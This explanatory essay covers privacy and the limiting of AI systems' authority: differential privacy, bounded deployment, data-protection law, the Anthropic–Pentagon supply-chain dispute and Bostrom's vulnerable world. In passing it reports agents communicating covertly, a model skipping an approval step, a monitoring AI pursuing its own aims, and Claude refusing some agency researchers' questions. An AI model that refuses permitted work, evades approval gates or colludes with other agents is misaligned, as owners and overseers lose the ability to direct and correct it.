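An organisation can avoid copying private data by running programs where the data is already stored. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for health research, did this in the spring of 2020, when doctors needed to know who was most likely to die of COVID-19. Researchers wrote their programs using dummy data, then ran them where the patients' records were held and received only summary tables. The first study covered more than 17 million adults. The platform publishes a log of every program that runs, so outsiders can see what researchers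 asked. The method suits questions that people can write down in advance, but each new question takes programming and checking, and nobody can browse the records freely.

Summary tables can still reveal private facts about individuals. Suppose someone asks how many people on Katherine Byrne's street receive a disability benefit, then asks again but excludes anyone with her date of birth. If the answers are 12 and 11, and nobody else on the street has that date of birth, the person asking has learned that Byrne receives the benefit.

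Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, protects against this by adding random noise to each answer. It limits how much any answer can depend on one person's data. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ only in one person's records, and any set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Pr means probability, and a smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including Byrne's records can raise the probability of any answer by at most about 10.5 per cent. For a count, the computer can achieve this by adding random noise that changes the answer by an average of 10. This hardly affects a total of 30,000 claimants, but it makes the count for Byrne's street useless.

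Protection weakens with every answer. Under basic composition, the simplest rule for adding up the loss, the values of ε for each query are summed:

100 queries × 0.1 = 10

The limit is then e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which guarantees almost nothing. This is because someone who asks the same question 100 times and gets fresh noise each time can average the answers, cutting the typical error from 10 to about one. A more refined rule lowers the exponent from 10 to about 6.3 if the operator accepts a one-in-a-million allowance for the guarantee to fail. Either way, the operator has to set a total budget and stop answering when it runs out. A system that takes thousands of questions a day would soon use up its budget or have to add far more noise.

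Operators who use differential privacy often choose a weak guarantee to keep the data useful. The US Census Bureau used a total ε of 19.61 for the 2020 figures that states use to draw electoral districts, and some researchers still complained about errors in small places. Differential privacy also can't help with decisions about individuals. The city could use it to plan bus routes, but a benefits office that added noise to Byrne's income would pay her the wrong amount.

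### Limiting actions

Restricting what an AI system can change limits the damage it can do, even if it knows a great deal. Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for deliberately limiting an AI system's authority, connections and "consequence radius" (how far the effects of a failure can spread). Their definition lists scoped permissions, mediated tool access, isolation boundaries, rollback paths and human approval gates.

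Mediated access means that the AI's requests go through a separate program, which refuses any that break a fixed rule. Such a program could add up the water company agent's small changes to the pump and stop them long before they reached 28 per cent. It would also refuse a large change needed in an emergency, so a person must be available to make it. Isolation limits the spread of a fault by cutting connections, but engineers then have to install updates and transfer readings by hand.

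If limits make the approved assistant too awkward to use, employees may paste their work into a public chatbot instead. Thapa and colleagues call such unapproved use "shadow AI" and give troubleshooting and incident analysis as examples. A city that sets strict limits therefore has to keep its approved assistant useful.

An approval gate holds an action until a person agrees to it. Reviewers tire, so the gate suits actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as ending someone's benefits. The program that mediates the model's actions has to enforce the gate, because a model could fail to follow an instruction to ask first.

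Rollback returns a system to an earlier state, but it can't undo harm outside the system, such as a leaked file or an ambulance delayed by an hour. The city can restore last night's signal timings in minutes, but if it restores last night's benefits database, it loses every claim that staff entered today. Logging each change separately lets engineers undo only the bad ones, but it requires more storage and regular tests.

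A manual fallback lets people switch the system off without stopping the service. When criminals encrypted computers at the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in March 2019, employees kept many plants running by hand and on paper. The company refused to pay a ransom but still lost about $70 million. Manual skills fade without practice, which is why the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly for fear of attacks on GPS. A drill takes staff time and slows the service, and it tests little unless the system is switched off.

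### The city assistant before and after

The city could replace its single assistant with separate agents, each with its own account.

| Part of the system | Before | After | What the city gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | The assistant reads faces and number plates and keeps them for 180 days | Cameras send the signals only vehicle counts; police keep encrypted footage for seven days and need a case number to search it | Evidence about older crimes |
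| Benefits | It reads every claim and can suspend payments | It reads the claim a caseworker has open and recommends; payment continues until she decides | Some money, because wrong payments last longer |
| Traffic signals | It can change any light | It chooses among timing plans that engineers have tested | Some fine adjustment |
| Combined searches | One account can search everything | Two departments must approve each search across stores | Speed in fraud inquiries |
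| Fallback | None | Fixed signal timings and a copy of last month's payments, which staff practise using every quarter | Staff time |

The old assistant could suspend a woman's benefit because a camera had recorded her at a workplace. In the new design, the benefits agent receives no images and cannot suspend benefits. The old assistant could also look up who owned a car and turn the traffic lights red in front of it, but the new signals agent does not receive number plates or names. The city can still give ambulances a green light, since a transmitter in the vehicle can request one without identifying anybody else.

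Some dangers remain. The signals agent could slow traffic in one district all day, and a bad recommendation could mislead a caseworker. The agents might also find a way to communicate, as OpenAI's agents did. Most seriously, the mayor could order engineers to reconnect everything. That would require new links, new keys and probably a contract, which would give the council, staff and courts time to object, but only the law can forbid it.

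### Laws on reusing data

The best-known rule against joining records is purpose limitation, in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. To judge whether a new use is compatible, they consider how closely it relates to the original purpose, how sensitive the data are, how it could affect the people concerned and what safeguards exist. For example, a city that filmed a street to count cars could not simply use the footage to check benefit claims.

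A parliament can authorise a new use of personal data if it is necessary and proportionate for an aim such as public security, and a separate directive covers the police. Governments therefore have more room to combine data than companies do, although courts can overrule them. The Netherlands used a system called SyRI to flag people as possible fraudsters, and let its agencies combine as many as 17 categories of data in it, including tax, benefits and housing. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI for violating the right to private life. The state had not disclosed how the risk model worked, so nobody could check whether the intrusion was justified.

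In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR. A separate proposal became the July 2026 law that postponed AI Act duties such as human oversight (Article 14). Under the GDPR proposal, data would not count as personal for an organisation that has no realistic way to identify the people in it, even if another organisation could. The proposal would also confirm that companies can often rely on a "legitimate interest" to develop AI with personal data. The narrower definition of personal data might exempt less than it seems to, because a language model that can identify forum users for a few dollars gives many more organisations a realistic way to identify people.

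Congress passed the US Privacy Act of 1974 after the Watergate scandal. According to *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026), Congress was responding to enemies lists, snooping on activists and federal employees, and computers that magnified such abuses. The Act forbids a federal agency to disclose a person's record without that person's written consent, with a dozen exceptions. The broadest covers any "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record, and the agency defines such uses by publishing a notice. Agencies can also share records for law enforcement, and can exempt some police and intelligence files from many of the Act's rules. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents.

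Under computer matching rules that Congress added in 1988, agencies that compare their files to check benefits must usually sign a written agreement, verify a match independently and give the person a chance to contest it before stopping a payment. These rules address the errors that record linkage produces, but enforcement is slow. A judge found that the new SAVE system violated the Privacy Act, but the government may still use it during the appeal.

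### Data the government can buy

The Privacy Act does little about commercial data brokers. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by two civil-liberties groups, describes how US agencies buy data that they would need a warrant or court order to demand. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had bought Americans' phone locations for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval to search them. The company X-Mode paid developers to put its code in their apps, including a Muslim prayer app and a dating app, and sold the location data it collected to military customers.

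The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what agencies can demand from communications and computing providers, but doesn't cover data brokers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to obtain seven days of a phone's past locations from the phone company. According to the ACLU and CDT, defence agencies say the decision does not apply to data anyone can buy. The office that oversees US intelligence has suggested several reasons why the decision might not apply, including that the seller may consent to the sale. It has also admitted that commercial data "can be misused to pry into private lives".

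Agencies can arrest people, unlike advertisers, so there is a stronger case for limiting the data they may buy. Agencies can object that it would be strange to forbid them what any advertiser may buy, but that is a better argument for restricting the sale itself than for leaving agencies free. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 that would have required a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. Montana passed a similar limit for its own agencies in 2025.

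### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Where the law doesn't limit how a system is used, a supplier can try to do so by contract. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. A dispute over the contract began in January 2026, when the department asked for "unrestricted use" of the company's models for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

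On 26 February, the company's chief executive published *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but wanted two exceptions to military use of the company's model, Claude: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He argued that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and, where legal, was so only because the law had not caught up with AI. He considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. To his knowledge, neither exception had slowed the armed forces' use of Claude. He said the department was contradicting itself by threatening both to declare the company a security risk and to treat its model as essential in order to force it to drop the exceptions.

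The government's main argument was about who commands the military. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* quotes Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, who thought existing policy was enough and the dispute was mostly about personalities and politics.

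Both sides had a point. A ban on something the Pentagon says it will never do should barely restrict it. But "mass surveillance" has no agreed definition, so a supplier that interprets the term would gain some influence over intelligence work. Even the ACLU and CDT, which supported Anthropic, noted reports that the company had not objected to its models being used on data collected under the foreign intelligence surveillance law, which can include Americans' messages. They also doubted that "lawful" was much of a limit, because the government had once secretly interpreted a power to collect "relevant" records as covering nearly every American phone call.

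On 27 February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, and his department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use the products in work for the department.

Anthropic sued under two laws and got different results. On 27 August, a federal court in California set aside the designation under one of them because that law covers sabotage by an adversary, not a company enforcing its contract in good faith, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*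 (2026).

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as "manipulating" a product, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". They cited Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic's objection to a potential operation as evidence of a risk, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer add that Anthropic had later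 resolved the refusals and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It argued that the ruling exposed companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no question important enough for the full court, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree to rehear the case because it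 had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the ban covers Defense Department work but not work for the rest of the federal government.

Preventing misuse can conflict with preventing loss of control. If a model refuses its owner's order to cut off ten thousand petitioners' bank cards, it protects the public. But the ability to refuse also makes the model harder for its owner to direct, and the owner may not know in advance which orders it will refuse. Limits outside the model, such as separate keys, are more predictable, but an owner who controls them can remove them.

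Contracts are a poor way to set these limits, because a customer who dislikes one supplier's terms can turn to another. Axios reported, for example, that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not explicitly rule out using AI on purchased data. In *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), EFF objects to letting a few powerful people decide everybody's exposure to surveillance in private negotiations, and blames Congress for failing to legislate. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told Axios that neither the Pentagon nor a company should write these rules.

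### The case for joining data

Keeping records apart can also lead to deaths. Eight-year-old Victoria Climbié died in London in 2000 after months of abuse by her great-aunt and the woman's partner. Social workers, police and hospital staff had each seen signs of it. A public inquiry found that they had missed at least 12 chances to intervene, partly because they shared information poorly. The CIA knew by early 2000 that two of the future 11 September hijackers were connected to al-Qaeda and that at least one had flown to Los Angeles. It did not have them added to the watchlist until August 2001.

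Keeping records separate also makes fraud easier. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2024 that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. When the Treasury gained fuller access to Social Security's death records, it prevented or recovered $31 million in wrong payments within five months. To reduce fraud, President Trump ordered agencies in March 2025 to eliminate "information silos" and give designated federal officials access to all unclassified agency records. Sharing records helps honest claimants too, because an office that can check their income itself doesn't need to ask for payslips.

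Most of these benefits do not require one system that holds all the data. To stop payments to the dead, the Treasury needs only a yes or no answer on whether the person with a given name, birth date and identification number has died. A hospital can ask whether a child is already known to social workers without reading the family's bank records. Combining data helps more when investigators do not know what to ask, such as when a gang files 50 claims in ten cities under different names but uses the same few bank accounts. Even then, they could look for matching account numbers in scrambled form and identify people only when they find a suspicious group. This would be slower than searching unscrambled data and would miss patterns that nobody had thought to look for.

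### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. Bombs turned out to be difficult to make, but nobody knew that in advance, and a dangerous pathogen could turn out to be easy to make.

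Bostrom hypothesizes that, if technology keeps developing, some set of inventions will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely. Constant monitoring might remedy the first weakness. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, AI screening the feeds, and officials intervening within minutes.

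Such monitoring would have to be nearly perfect. If one person in 100 million would use a weapon of this kind, 82 of the world's 8.2 billion people would do so. A system with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of them, independently, would still have a 56 per cent chance of missing at least one. At 99.99 per cent, that chance falls to under 1 per cent. This is why narrower policing would not be enough if Bostrom's worst case were real, and it is the best argument so far for a system like the one in this scenario.

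Bostrom did not claim that the hypothesis was true or recommend building the system now, and he warned of "turnkey totalitarianism". His proposal would put the private lives of everyone alive, and the means to act against them, in one structure with nobody outside it to intervene. A tyrant could take it over, or the AI that screens the feeds could fail or pursue aims of its own. Monitoring therefore makes people safer only if

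q < p × r

Here p is the chance that a black-ball technology would cause a catastrophe without monitoring, r is the share of that risk that monitoring would remove, and q is the chance that the monitoring system would cause an equally bad catastrophe. If p were 10 per cent over a century and r were 80 per cent, q would have to be below 8 per cent over the same period for monitoring to reduce the overall risk.

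Nobody can estimate these numbers well, but the risk behind p depends on an invention that may never come, while the risk behind q begins as soon as somebody builds the system. Today's methods of auditing and supervising AI give little reason to be confident that q would be small. Governments can also monitor dangerous materials instead of people. International inspectors already use seals and cameras to account for nuclear material in more than 180 countries, and many companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders. These measures would fail against a weapon made from kitchen supplies. If such a weapon appeared, Bostrom's argument would become much harder to answer, though governments could still try to restrict the instructions first.

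### Limits that could survive competition

A limit is more likely to last if the organisation that pays for it also benefits from it. Least privilege, separate keys, rollback and practised fallback procedures protect a bank or a water company from thieves and breakdowns, so it has its own reasons to keep them. Managers may still cut these safeguards in a year with few incidents, but insurers and regulators can check that they exist.

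Deletion, purpose limitation and differential privacy mostly protect people other than the company that applies them. A company that deletes its customers' location data loses income to a rival that sells it, so these limits need a law that applies to both. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, with fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, so a company cannot escape it by moving its head office abroad. Contractual limits are the weakest unless most suppliers insist on them, because a supplier that refuses a customer loses the business to another supplier.

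Rivalry between states is less of an obstacle to domestic limits than governments sometimes suggest. Barring an American benefits office from searching street cameras gives China no military advantage. A combined store of data may even help a rival that breaks into it. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers, widely believed to be working for China, had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office.

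Approval gates on weapons and cyber operations are much less likely to survive, because a government may fear that waiting for a person to approve an action will let its enemy act first. Neither side can easily see whether the other still requires approval. Rival governments can still agree to keep human control where both fear an accident more than a delay. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither country has a way to verify that the other is complying.

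Sudden fear puts more pressure on these limits than ordinary competition does. Congress expanded surveillance powers within weeks of the 11 September attacks and didn't end the NSA's bulk collection of phone records until 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. Deleting data and keeping systems separate are harder to reverse than legal limits on how data may be used, which a legislature can repeal in a day. Footage that police deleted last month can't be searched, and engineers would need time to connect cameras and benefits files that had never shared a network.
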